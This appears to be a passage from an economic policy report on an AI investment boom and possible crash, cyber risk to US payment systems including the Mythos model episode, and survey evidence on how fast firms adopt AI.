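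Profits have supported much of the rise in share prices. Warsh reported that profits at S&P 500 companies had grown by more than 20 percent in a year. According to Yicai, the Fed found that the market's forward price-earnings ratio, the price of shares relative to the profits analysts expect, had fallen over the past year because expected profits had risen. In a typical bubble, prices rise faster than profits and the ratio goes up.

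The Fed found that strong cash flows had limited the need to borrow among the hyperscalers, the biggest spenders, at least until this year. Many of the telecom companies that laid fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s depended on borrowed money from the start, and much of their cable sat unused for years. AI companies already have customers, with token sales up more than sixfold in the year to August, and the models have kept improving.

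The recent sell-off fits this view in one respect. Analysts kept raising their revenue forecasts for the neoclouds while the companies lost half their value. Krishna concluded that investors doubted the borrowing and the financing terms, not the demand for AI. If he is right, some companies borrowed too much to supply a product that people want. Shareholders and lenders could still lose a lot of money, but that isn't quite the same as AI "disappointing".

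The weak point in this case is that the profits partly depend on the boom. If a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips, the seller records the full amount as revenue at once. The buyer spreads the cost over the chips' working life, recording $12 billion a year if they last five years. Their combined profits therefore look high while spending is growing. When the buyer stops ordering, the seller's revenue disappears, but the buyer still has years of costs to record.

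Chip designers and cloud companies also invest in AI companies that then buy their products. The ECB warned that such circular financing makes it hard to tell how much demand there really is. Purchases that customers fund with a supplier's investment are much weaker evidence of demand than purchases they fund from their own revenue, and the published sales figures combine the two.

On balance, the evidence suggests that demand for AI is real, but that investors have paid for much more demand than exists so far. That doesn't necessarily mean prices are too high, because today's investment could pay off if revenues keep multiplying. But a couple of years of merely good growth might be enough to cause a crash.

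### What others expect an AI crash to cost

In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that a moderate fall in AI share valuations, combined with tighter financial conditions, would lower global growth by about 0.4 percentage points from its forecast of 3.3 percent. That would be a noticeable slowdown but far from a world recession. The effect would be larger in the United States, where most of the shareholders and much of the investment are.

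Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, considered a much bigger fall in The Economist in October 2025. She calculated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion. It could cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about 2 points, not counting any drop in investment. This is close to the result of the calculation above, since cutting spending by three cents for each dollar of a $20 trillion loss would reduce it by $600 billion, also about 2 percent of GDP. She added that foreign investors could lose more than $15 trillion, which would reduce spending on American exports.

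The Bank of England concentrated on how losses would spread. In its November 2026 report it estimated the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion and warned that these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue. It also described a week in which the companies in the Nasdaq composite, an index with many technology companies, had lost more than $4 trillion of value. Some hedge funds had made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, but other markets were little affected and prices partly rebounded. The Bank thought a more severe shock could force global investors to sell government bonds as well.

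These estimates differ mainly because they assume crashes of different sizes, and none of them shows how likely a crash is. Warsh's description is too vague to place his scenario among them, but he expects a "more notable" rise in unemployment than in the displacement scenario, which would fit a crash like Gopinath's better than the IMF's moderate correction.

### What happened after the dot-com crash

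The closest precedent is the collapse of internet and telecom shares between March 2000 and October 2002. The S&P 500 fell by 49 percent and the Nasdaq by 78 percent. Business investment fell by nearly a tenth over 2001 and 2002. The recession was short and mild, lasting from March to November 2001, and GDP still grew by about 1 percent that year. Unemployment rose from 3.8 percent in April 2000 to 6.3 percent in June 2003. Besides the fall in shares, the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and a series of accounting scandals hurt the economy.

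Low inflation allowed the Fed to cut its interest rate from 6.5 percent at the start of 2001 to 1 percent by mid-2003. In late 2026 inflation was well above target, so the Fed might not be able to respond as strongly.

A crash today would also be larger relative to the economy than in 2000, because households own more shares compared with GDP. Yicai reported the Fed's view that the pace of data center investment might soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom cycle.

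The recovery without productivity gains is the part of Warsh's scenario that fits the precedent worst. Output per hour grew by around 4 percent in 2002 and almost as fast in 2003. From 2000 to 2007 it grew by an average of 2.7 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent in the 1990s. Investors lost their money, but firms kept the computers and software they had bought during the boom and the knowledge of how to use them. A common explanation for the productivity growth is that firms needed several more years to reorganize their work around this equipment.

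Those gains didn't help workers much at first. Firms increased output without hiring, and unemployment kept rising for nineteen months after the recession ended. The US economy went through something like Warsh's third scenario and then a mild version of his second. If the Fed treated the scenarios as mutually exclusive, it could be unprepared for an AI crash followed by several years of fast productivity growth and weak hiring.

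The 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, was followed by slow productivity growth in the 2010s. Credit may explain part of the difference, since banks lend less to new and growing firms after heavy losses. But the economist John Fernald dated the start of the slowdown to before the crisis, when the gains from information technology had already begun to fade. If he is right, the crisis can't have started it. The comparison still gives some reason to worry more about a crash after a debt-financed AI boom than about one in which shareholders bear most of the losses.

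AI also differs from the internet in ways that could make Warsh right. Fiber-optic cable laid in 1999 was still useful in 2010, but chips bought in 2026 will probably be outdated by the early 2030s. The leading labs also need money to keep improving their models. OpenAI's loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue, so a crash that cut off new funding would force it to raise prices or spend less on research. The crash would then help cause the technological disappointment that investors had feared.

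Even so, existing models wouldn't disappear. Firms have adopted AI more slowly than it has improved, so they could keep gaining from these models for years. A crash might lower the price of using them, as bankrupt data center operators sold their capacity cheaply. Productivity would gain nothing only if the models were much less useful in ordinary work than they now seem, or if firms stopped adopting them.

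The missing productivity in this last part of the scenario would cost the country much more than the slump. If output stayed 2 percent below normal for two years, the country would lose about 4 percent of one year's GDP. If AI would otherwise have added a percentage point to growth every year for ten years, going without it would cost about 55 percent of one year's GDP over the decade. Lower interest rates could shorten the slump but would do little to make up for the missing productivity.

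## Attacks on critical infrastructure

Warsh's warning about infrastructure is compatible with all three of his economic scenarios, because a cyberattack on the payment system could come during an AI boom or an AI bust. The danger concerns the Fed directly because the Fed runs some of the country's most important payment systems, supervises many of the banks that use them, and lends to banks that run short of cash.

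US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would seriously harm the country's security, economy, or public health or safety. The government counts sixteen sectors, including energy, water, communications and financial services. The Fed's power over these sectors varies widely.

| The Fed's position | Examples |
|---|---|
| Runs | Fedwire, for large payments between banks, and FedNow, for instant payments at any hour |
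| Oversees | Many banks, some private payment networks, some technology companies that serve banks |
| Depends on | Electricity, telephone and internet networks, cloud computing |

Fed supervisors can tell a bank to fix its software, but they have no such power over an electricity company.

Fedwire carried more than $3 trillion a day in 2020, so about seven days of payments equaled a year's GDP. FedNow, which opened in 2023, is far smaller. FedScoop reported that at his confirmation hearing in April, Warsh said US payment systems were "in need of substantial reform" and that some people called FedNow "FedYesterday". He wanted US systems to be safer, but also more efficient and more competitive with foreign ones.

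The Fed's emergency lending matters because even a sound bank can run out of cash when payments stop. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged offices and communication lines in lower Manhattan, some banks couldn't send payments. The Fed lent banks about $45 billion on 12 September, compared with well under $1 billion on a normal day.

### How an outage spreads

The main study of the subject is *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, by three New York Fed economists (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020). It distinguishes attacks that expose data from attacks that shut down systems or corrupt records. A leak of customer data damages a bank's finances and reputation, but its payments continue. A shutdown stops payments, and corrupted records can stop them for longer because the bank has to work out who owns what before it can safely pay anyone.

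Banks pay each other over Fedwire with reserves, the money in their accounts at the Fed. A bank under attack may be unable to send payment instructions, but it still receives other banks' payments. If a large bank that normally sends and receives $100 billion a day can't send anything, it ends the day with an extra $100 billion in reserves, and the other banks are short by the same amount. Eisenbach and colleagues compared such a bank to a black hole for liquidity (money that is ready to spend).

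The other banks may then make things worse. A bank that notices unusually little money coming in has good reason to protect itself by holding back its own payments until it knows more. The banks it pays then receive less and may do the same, stopping payments that the attack did not directly affect.

Depositors might behave differently than in an ordinary bank run, where people usually rush to withdraw because those who come first get their money. If the attack has blocked withdrawals, the bank's customers gain nothing by rushing. But customers of other banks may worry that theirs is next, and they can still get their money out.

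An attack can also reach many banks at once through a company that supplies all of them. In 2023 an attack on ION Markets, which provides trading software, left some of its customers unable to process derivatives trades. Customers of the same supplier may have no financial dealings with each other, so a regulator who looked only at who lends to whom would miss the connection.

### The New York Fed's estimates

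Eisenbach and colleagues called their study a "pre-mortem", an analysis of a disaster before it happens. They took the actual Fedwire payments for each day of 2018, deleted everything that one large bank had sent, and recalculated how much money every other bank would have had that evening. They counted a bank as impaired if:

reserves at the end of the day < average of the past 30 days − 2 × standard deviation

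The standard deviation measures how much a bank's reserves usually vary. A bank whose reserves average $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, would be impaired if they fell below $8 billion.

The economists simulated an attack on each of the five banks most active on Fedwire, which together send nearly half of all payments by value. On average, losing one of them for a day impaired only 6 percent of institutions, but these held 38 percent of bank assets, not counting the attacked bank. In the journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), that share of assets was 31 percent. An attack on a technology supplier shared by several large and medium-sized banks impaired banks with 60 percent of assets. The effects also varied by region. In Ohio, where a few very active banks hold much of the market, an attack on one of the five impaired 53 percent of the banking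 sector on average.

These results are less alarming than they sound. An impaired bank has unusually low reserves but hasn't failed, and it can normally borrow what it lacks. The basic version also assumes that other banks continue paying the attacked bank all day. If they learned of the attack and stopped, they would keep more of their money.

In the study, payments worth more than 2.5 times daily GDP could fail to go through if banks hoarded cash. GDP in 2018 was about $82 billion per business day, so the missing payments would come to roughly $200 billion, or about 7 percent of the $2.8 trillion that Fedwire carried each day. Most would have been transfers between financial institutions, and banks could make many of them a day or two later, so the country would not lose two and a half days of output.

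Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that an attack would leave the other banks short by $122 billion after one day and by about $1 trillion after five, at a time when all banks together held only around $2 trillion in reserves. Losses could also become permanent if the attack destroyed the records needed to settle the missing payments. For the worst-hit 5 percent of impaired banks, a single day's shortfall was at least 37 percent of their main capital, which protects a bank from insolvency.

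Actual events have been milder. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) examines an attack that forced a supplier of banking technology offline for several days. Its customers had trouble sending payments, but emergency plans at the banks and the supplier cut the effect by more than half. Banks that didn't use the supplier still received less money than they expected. According to an earlier version of the study, *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), these banks drew on their reserves if they had enough. Otherwise, smaller banks borrowed from the Fed and larger ones from other banks.

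The Fed also gave the supplier's customers extra hours to submit payments. These measures prevented another round of missed payments, which is good evidence that preparation works, although an attack on one of the five most active banks would be a much harder test.

*When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025), a later paper by the New York Fed economists, estimated that an attack on one of the five largest banks would have had about 50 percent more impact in late February and early March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, than in the rest of the year. Nervous investors trade more, so banks make more payments, and a larger share of those payments passes through the biggest banks. The estimated impact began to fall in the second week of March, when the Fed supplied banks with large amounts of money.

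A cyberattack could do much more damage during an AI crash, Warsh's third scenario, than the same attack would in a calm month, because the crash would bring heavy trading and strain lenders. Modeling the attack and the crash separately would miss this effect.

### What the Fed could do during an attack

Emergency loans can replace the money that other banks are missing, but they can't repair the attacked bank's computers. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore discussed less familiar measures. Regulators could temporarily relax liquidity rules so that banks don't hoard money just to comply with them. They could also publicly confirm that certain banks are unaffected. In an extreme case, the government could declare a bank holiday, closing banks until they restored their records.

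The economists also raised the idea of public backup facilities for the most important markets. A single bank has little reason to pay for one, because most of the benefit would go to others. Banks may also expect to borrow from each other in an emergency without realizing that the same attack could hit all of them.

Interest rates would hardly help during the outage itself. A cut does nothing for a firm whose bank can't process the payroll.

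### The alarm over Mythos

AI made this more urgent for the Fed on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because it found in tests that the model could find hidden weaknesses in software faster and on a larger scale than any person or existing tool. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave a small group of firms access to the model to help them strengthen their defenses. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, briefed the chief executives of five of the most important banks, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*.

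Officials arranged the meeting in a hurry, though Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) noted that many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said the meeting was meant to make sure the executives knew about the risks (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). Neither account describes an attack that had already happened.

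Two weeks later, Senator Pete Ricketts asked Warsh how he would modernize the Fed's risk assessments and scenario planning for models like Mythos. Warsh answered that the pace of change was accelerating and that a reform-minded central bank "needs to be on the front end of it", but he did not propose a specific exercise. His remark in San Francisco was almost as general. There is no sign that Fed staff have since modeled an attack.

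The Fed itself had no access to Mythos for at least three months after warning the banks, while other institutions started repairing their systems, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reposted. The Fed declined to comment. Without access, its supervisors would have had to rely largely on what Anthropic and the banks told them about the danger.

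### What regulators have asked of banks

Regulators abroad were quicker to tell banks what to do. The European Central Bank (ECB) urged banks in May to fix weaknesses faster, when US regulators had set no formal expectations, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (2026). Canada's bank regulator gave a similar warning in July, according to The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

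The reason for the hurry is easiest to see as a race between the bank and the attackers, which begins when a flaw becomes known:

days exposed = days the bank takes to fix the flaw − days attackers take to exploit it

Suppose a bank needs 45 days to fix a security flaw and attackers need 60 days to exploit it. The bank is safe because it finishes first. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 10 days, the bank is exposed for 35 days, even though it is no slower than before. If AI also cuts the bank's time to 8 days, the bank is safe again.

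In a speech at a government roundtable on 1 May, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said AI brought clear risks but might also greatly benefit cybersecurity (*Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, 2026). She mostly asked questions, such as how the rules on outside suppliers should apply to AI tools that banks buy. According to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026), she said in September that bank boards and managers should act early to prevent cyber incidents, and that oversight should depend on a bank's size and complexity.

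By October the Fed and two other US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used AI agents in their defenses, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. The attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied supports this emphasis on recovery, because emergency plans did much to limit the damage.

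Small banks can't afford the same defenses as large ones, and Bowman's idea of adjusting oversight to size would save them money. Its weakness is that a group of small banks failing together could impair a large one. Eisenbach and colleagues found that on 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, the loss of a group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could have impaired one of the five most active banks. When they included US branches of foreign banks, this was possible on 180 days. Such a group is unlikely to fail together by accident, but the risk is higher if all its members use the same supplier.

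A related dispute concerns how readily supervisors should criticize banks. In her May speech Bowman said that the Fed was concentrating on material financial risks, the ones that cause banks to fail (Federal Reserve, 2026). According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators in October to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism, warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Material risks are difficult to identify in software because a flaw may cause no losses for years and then suddenly threaten a bank's survival.

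Some indirect evidence suggests that strict supervision helps. Cuadros-Solas, Chiarella and colleagues (2026), in *Cyberattacks, Banking Stability and the Value of Supervisory Strictness*, found that shares of banks that had suffered cyberattacks before the 2023 banking crisis held up better during it. They think supervisors had been stricter with these banks, which made them less vulnerable. But the banks may also have become more careful on their own.

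### The threat in late 2026

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI named no victims or suspects. Earlier that week the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These statements show that such attacks were happening, but not how much harm they did.

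The FBI's advice was mostly ordinary security practice, such as watching networks for suspicious activity, fixing weaknesses and keeping intruders out. These measures probably stop most attacks, whether or not the attacker uses AI. That is reassuring for a well-run bank, but less so for the system as a whole. If ordinary defenses stop 99 percent of attacks and AI raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 5,000, the number that succeed rises from 10 to 50. Many organizations also neglect these measures, and a well-run bank may have one of them as a supplier.

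Anand and colleagues reported that the security company CrowdStrike believed someone in China had probably used AI tools in a hack on South Korean banks. They also reported that an anonymous senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banking and financial markets within six months, but they cited no forecast from a regulator.

Defenders have the same technology. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell cited Project Glasswing as an example of how models like Mythos can help companies strengthen their defenses and write safer software. Defenders also have the advantage of being able to examine their own systems from the inside. But a bank has to fix many weaknesses, since an attacker needs only one, and it must test each repair to make sure it doesn't cause an outage.

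Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, warned on Warsh's panel in San Francisco of a coming "technology rebuild", according to Stan. If he meant that companies will have to replace old systems instead of repairing them, banks would face some of the largest bills, since many still rely on software that is decades old. Arora's company sells security products and would profit from such spending.

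A rebuild would look like an investment boom in the economic data and would raise GDP while it lasted. Some of the new systems would be more efficient, but much of the money would only keep firms as safe as they were before AI. That spending would contribute little to the productivity growth in Warsh's favorable scenario.

### Why an attack is hard to model

The average damage from attacks is harder to estimate than the average damage from hurricanes because attackers choose their targets. Eisenbach and colleagues found that an attack on the worst possible day of 2018 would have had about 63 percent more impact than one on an average day. Few attackers would know enough to pick that day, but the gap shows how far an average can understate the danger. Attackers also react to defenses, so the record of past attacks becomes less useful as banks learn from it.

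The record is also short. As of January 2025, according to Eisenbach and colleagues, no cyberattack had seriously disrupted the US financial system as a whole. Suppose that means 25 years without such an attack. The chance of such a run would be 78 percent if the true risk were 1 percent a year, and still about 5 percent if it were 11 percent a year. The record is therefore consistent with either a remote danger or a fairly large one, even if AI had changed nothing. Warsh's three economic scenarios at least have partial precedents in the productivity boom of the 1990s, the China shock and the dot-com crash.

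Information about smaller attacks is poor too. Banks rarely publish details, and financial firms took more than half a year on average to discover a breach, according to 2020 figures that Eisenbach and colleagues cited. Even an obvious outage can be hard to explain at first. Skinner noted that widespread failures in November had affected Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies, and that officials attributed most of them to technical faults. A bank that suddenly stops receiving payments has to decide within hours whether to hold back its own, probably without knowing whether it is facing an attack.

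FRB/US, the staff's main economic model, is also poorly suited to the problem. It uses quarterly time steps and does not include a payment system. An attack that stopped a tenth of the country's output for five working days would reduce output for the quarter by about 0.8 percent. Much of the lost output might be recovered in the next quarter, so the model would show a brief dip. A lasting loss of trust in banks would do far more harm, but the modeler would have to choose its size and enter it by hand.

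A more practical approach is to assume that an attack succeeds and trace what happens next, as the New York Fed economists did. Brando, Kotidis and colleagues (2022), writing for the Fed, proposed adding cyber risk to its existing work on financial stability in this way, by asking how the financial system would amplify the initial loss. They thought the measurement of such effects was at an early stage. Such a scenario doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is, but it can help the Fed judge how much it might have to lend, which suppliers too many banks share, and how long banks could manage without those suppliers.

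## What economists and executives told Warsh about the pace of adoption

AI can raise productivity or displace workers only as fast as firms put it to use. According to Central Banking, economists at the San Francisco conference told Warsh that this pace depends on firms rather than on the technology. They described AI use as "wide but shallow", meaning that many firms use AI but most use it for only a small part of their work.

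The second panel consisted of three economists, Nick Bloom, Jonathan Levin and Cecilia Rouse, and a computer scientist, Dan Huttenlocher. Central Banking credited the two points to the economists as a group, so neither point can be attributed to a particular speaker. But Bloom has helped survey thousands of executives about AI, and the results fit both points.

### What slows a firm down

For most firms, buying AI is easier than putting it to use. An insurer that wants AI to settle car claims, for example, may first have to clean and connect records spread across several old systems. Claims handlers must learn when the AI is likely to be wrong. Managers have to decide who is responsible if it rejects a valid claim, and the lawyers may want a person to check every rejection. If checking takes as long as the old job did, the insurer gains nothing until it redesigns the process.

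Suppose AI could save this insurer $2 million a year, the AI service costs $100,000 a year, and the reorganization costs $4 million. The project would pay for itself in a little over two years. Making the AI service free would shorten that by only about a month.

Fast progress in AI can even delay adoption. If the insurer expects next year's models to halve the cost of reorganizing, it does slightly better by waiting a year, because it saves $2 million on the reorganization and gives up $1.9 million in savings.

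Neil Ashe, who runs the lighting company Acuity, made the economists' point at a Stanford forum in November 2025, on a panel that Bloom moderated. He said that "the technology is not the hard part" and that the difficulty lay in changing the company, according to *Cutting through the AI noise*, an account of the forum by its host, the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR.

But how quickly firms change depends partly on what the technology can do, because better AI can also make reorganizing cheaper. For example, it can operate the insurer's old systems the way an employee would, so that nobody has to connect them.

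### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Economists often compare AI with electricity. Commercial power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

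In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but left the work itself unchanged. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done and put them in cheaper single-story buildings. An owner with a good steam plant had little reason to scrap it, so much of the change came only when firms built new factories. Productivity in American manufacturing grew unusually fast in the 1920s.

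AI may well spread faster, because firms can rent it instead of buying much equipment, though they still bear the cost of reorganizing. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that more than half of firms had already invested in AI, though many smaller ones were only beginning. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, they reported that most adopters rent AI from outside providers.

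Reorganizing can also make productivity look worse at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. It arises because statisticians rarely count a new way of working as something a firm has produced:

measured productivity = (true output − unmeasured investment) / hours worked

Suppose a firm of 100 people produces $10 million of services a year, then assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Its sales fall to $9.5 million while its hours stay the same, so its measured productivity drops by 5 percent. A year later the five return to their jobs and the firm produces $11 million. Measured productivity jumps by almost 16 percent, although the firm is only 10 percent more productive than before the redesign. On a graph, the dip and the rise look roughly like a J.

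The same thing can happen to a whole economy. If unmeasured investment grows from nothing to 2 percent of output over five years, measured productivity growth will be about 0.4 percentage points a year too low during that time. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that US multifactor productivity would have been 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017 if the unmeasured investment that went with computers and software had been counted.

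Some direct evidence supports an AI dip. Kristina McElheran and co-authors found in Census data on manufacturers that firms adopting AI became less productive at first, and that productivity fell most at older firms. Their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they cover industrial uses of AI more than the kind of AI most offices now have.

The J-curve explanation is hard to disprove early on, because firms that waste time on a useless technology also become less productive. A 2026 literature review by the International Center for Law & Economics concluded that researchers had not yet settled whether the economy is in this kind of adjustment phase.

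### When the extra growth would come

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped path. Adoption is slow at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slow again when few potential users remain. A common formula for this is:

share adopted = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (t − T)))

Here t is the date, T is the date when adoption reaches half, and k sets the speed. Suppose that firms now use AI fully in 5 percent of their work and that using it fully everywhere would raise productivity by 10 percent. The table compares a faster path (k = 0.6) with a slower one (k = 0.3).

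| Years from now | Faster path: share at end of period | Faster path: added to growth each year | Slower path: share at end of period | Slower path: added to growth each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 15 percent | 0.5 points | 9 percent | 0.2 points |
| 3–4 | 37 percent | 1.1 points | 15 percent | 0.3 points |
| 5–6 | 66 percent | 1.5 points | 24 percent | 0.5 points |
| 7–8 | 86 percent | 1.0 points | 37 percent | 0.6 points |
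| 9–10 | 96 percent | 0.5 points | 51 percent | 0.7 points |

Extra growth peaks after about five years on the faster path and after about ten on the slower one, where the peak is half as high. Both paths end with the same total gain. For the first two years they differ by about 0.3 points a year, which is small compared with the usual revisions to productivity data. Warsh wanted to know what AI would do within six months, a year, 18 months and longer, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026). By this arithmetic, he would learn little from the first 18 months of data about which path the economy was on.

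When growth peaks also depends on how much firms use AI now. On the faster path, growth peaks in a little over two years if firms already use AI fully in 20 percent of their work, but in six and a half years if the figure is 2 percent. Anyone who counts the firms using AI will therefore expect the peak much sooner than someone who measures the share of work done with AI.

### How many firms use AI

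The largest source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and about 20,000 answered each round in late 2025, according to the Fed Board note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). At first the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) reported in *AI and Employment* that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025.

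The Bureau then broadened the question to AI use "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18 percent. With the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If adoption continued at that pace along an S-shaped curve, half of US businesses would be using AI by about the end of 2028.

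AI use is much higher among larger firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same data that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October, up from around 30 percent in February. He was following up on a chart from September 2025 that appeared to show large companies cutting back on AI, with reported use falling from about 14 to 12 percent over that summer. The later figures suggest that the dip did not reflect the longer trend, although the new wording prevents a direct comparison.

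Executives report much wider use. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. Around nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

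Census data are consistent with this on employment. When the Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment, 95.7 percent said it had made no difference. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

The executives expected larger effects soon. On average they predicted that over three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, while employees in the United States expected it to increase employment by 0.5 percent. American executives predicted a productivity gain of 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 percentage points a year, which is most of the extra growth that Jason Furman expects. About 75 percent of executives expected their firms to be using AI within three years, not many more than already did, so most of the predicted gain must come from heavier use at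 firms that already use it.

### How much workers use it

The Real-Time Population Survey covers workers instead of firms. In November 2025, about 41 percent of them used generative AI for work, according to Allen, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week. By comparison, Stephanie Aliaga of JPMorgan estimated that 72 percent of current tasks are exposed to AI, software and some robotics, EconoTimes reported.

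Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used the same survey to look at detailed occupations and tasks. Workers in many occupations had adopted AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half had. This is some of the best evidence for the economists' argument, because if two people do nearly the same work and only one uses AI, the technology can't be what is holding the other back. The difference may come from their employers, since one may forbid AI while another pays for it, but two colleagues at the same firm may also choose differently.

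The share of workers using AI at all and the share using it daily both grew by about 32 percent over the year to November 2025, but daily use started much lower. If each continued along an S-shaped path at that year's pace, any use would pass half of workers around the autumn of 2026, and daily use would not do so until 2032. One year of survey data is a weak basis for a projection that long, but the gap shows how someone could conclude from the same survey that the peak of growth is close or far away, depending on the measure.

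Token sales suggest that use has since become less shallow. Warsh reported in August that sales at the two leading AI companies had grown more than sixfold in a year. The share of US businesses using AI rose by only about 40 percent over a similar period. Some of the tokens went to consumers and foreign customers, but a gap this large probably means that the heaviest business users were buying far more than before. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, still judged that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The two findings are compatible if a few firms account for most of the growth.

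### Why the surveys disagree

| Source | Date | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | December 2025 | Share of firms using AI | 18 percent |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Share of workers using generative AI at work | 41 percent |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | November 2025 | Share of workers whose firm uses AI | 78 percent |

All three results could be correct. For example, an economy could have nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910. If only the big firm uses AI, and 300 of its employees use it, then 10 percent of firms and 30 percent of workers use AI, while 91 percent of workers are employed at a firm that uses it.

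The American economy has a milder version of this imbalance. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. Allen thought differences in the surveys' samples and in what they count probably explained most of the disagreement. But counting workers instead of firms closes only part of the gap. Census researchers found that the 18 percent of firms using AI employed about 32 percent of workers, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. That is still 46 points below the Atlanta Fed's figure.

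Question wording probably explains much of the rest. When the Census Bureau stopped asking only about AI used to produce goods or services, measured adoption among manufacturers rose from about 5 percent to about 12 percent. A factory that used AI to write advertisements could now answer yes. Allen suggested that businesses may still take the Census question to mean substantial use, while executives answering other surveys may count any use.

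Survey results also depend on who answers. Around a tenth of Census respondents didn't know whether their business used AI. Senior executives should know more, but they may feel pressure to report AI use because investors and boards expect it. Since 19 October the Census Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", which may also confuse respondents.

None of the three results measures how much work AI does, which matters most for productivity. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, argued that researchers need accurate, detailed answers about how firms and workers use AI, and that partial answers aren't enough while policymakers are struggling to keep up.

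### What the executives reported

The executives described much bigger effects. Max Levchin, the chief executive of Affirm, told Warsh that AI had made the company's engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80 percent, according to *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026). The two figures are one claim, because if an engineer's pay stays the same and output rises fivefold, the labor cost of each feature falls by 80 percent. The figures therefore seem to leave out what Affirm pays for the AI.

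Even if the claim is exactly right, it covers only software development. If that makes up 20 percent of a company's costs, an 80 percent saving reduces total costs by 16 percent. If it made up 2 percent of costs nationwide and every firm matched Affirm, the one-time saving would be 1.6 percent. Firms would also build more software because it was cheaper, which would add to the gain, but the extra features would probably be worth less than the ones they would have built anyway.

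Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, reported that AI tools for transcribing appointments saved some physicians two to four hours a day on paperwork. The average across all physicians could be much lower. It would be 36 minutes if, for example, a fifth of them saved three hours a day and the others saved nothing. The average saving was smaller still in a randomized trial of 238 physicians at UCLA, published in 2025, in which one such tool cut the time spent on notes by about 10 percent and another made no significant difference. The tools have probably improved since.

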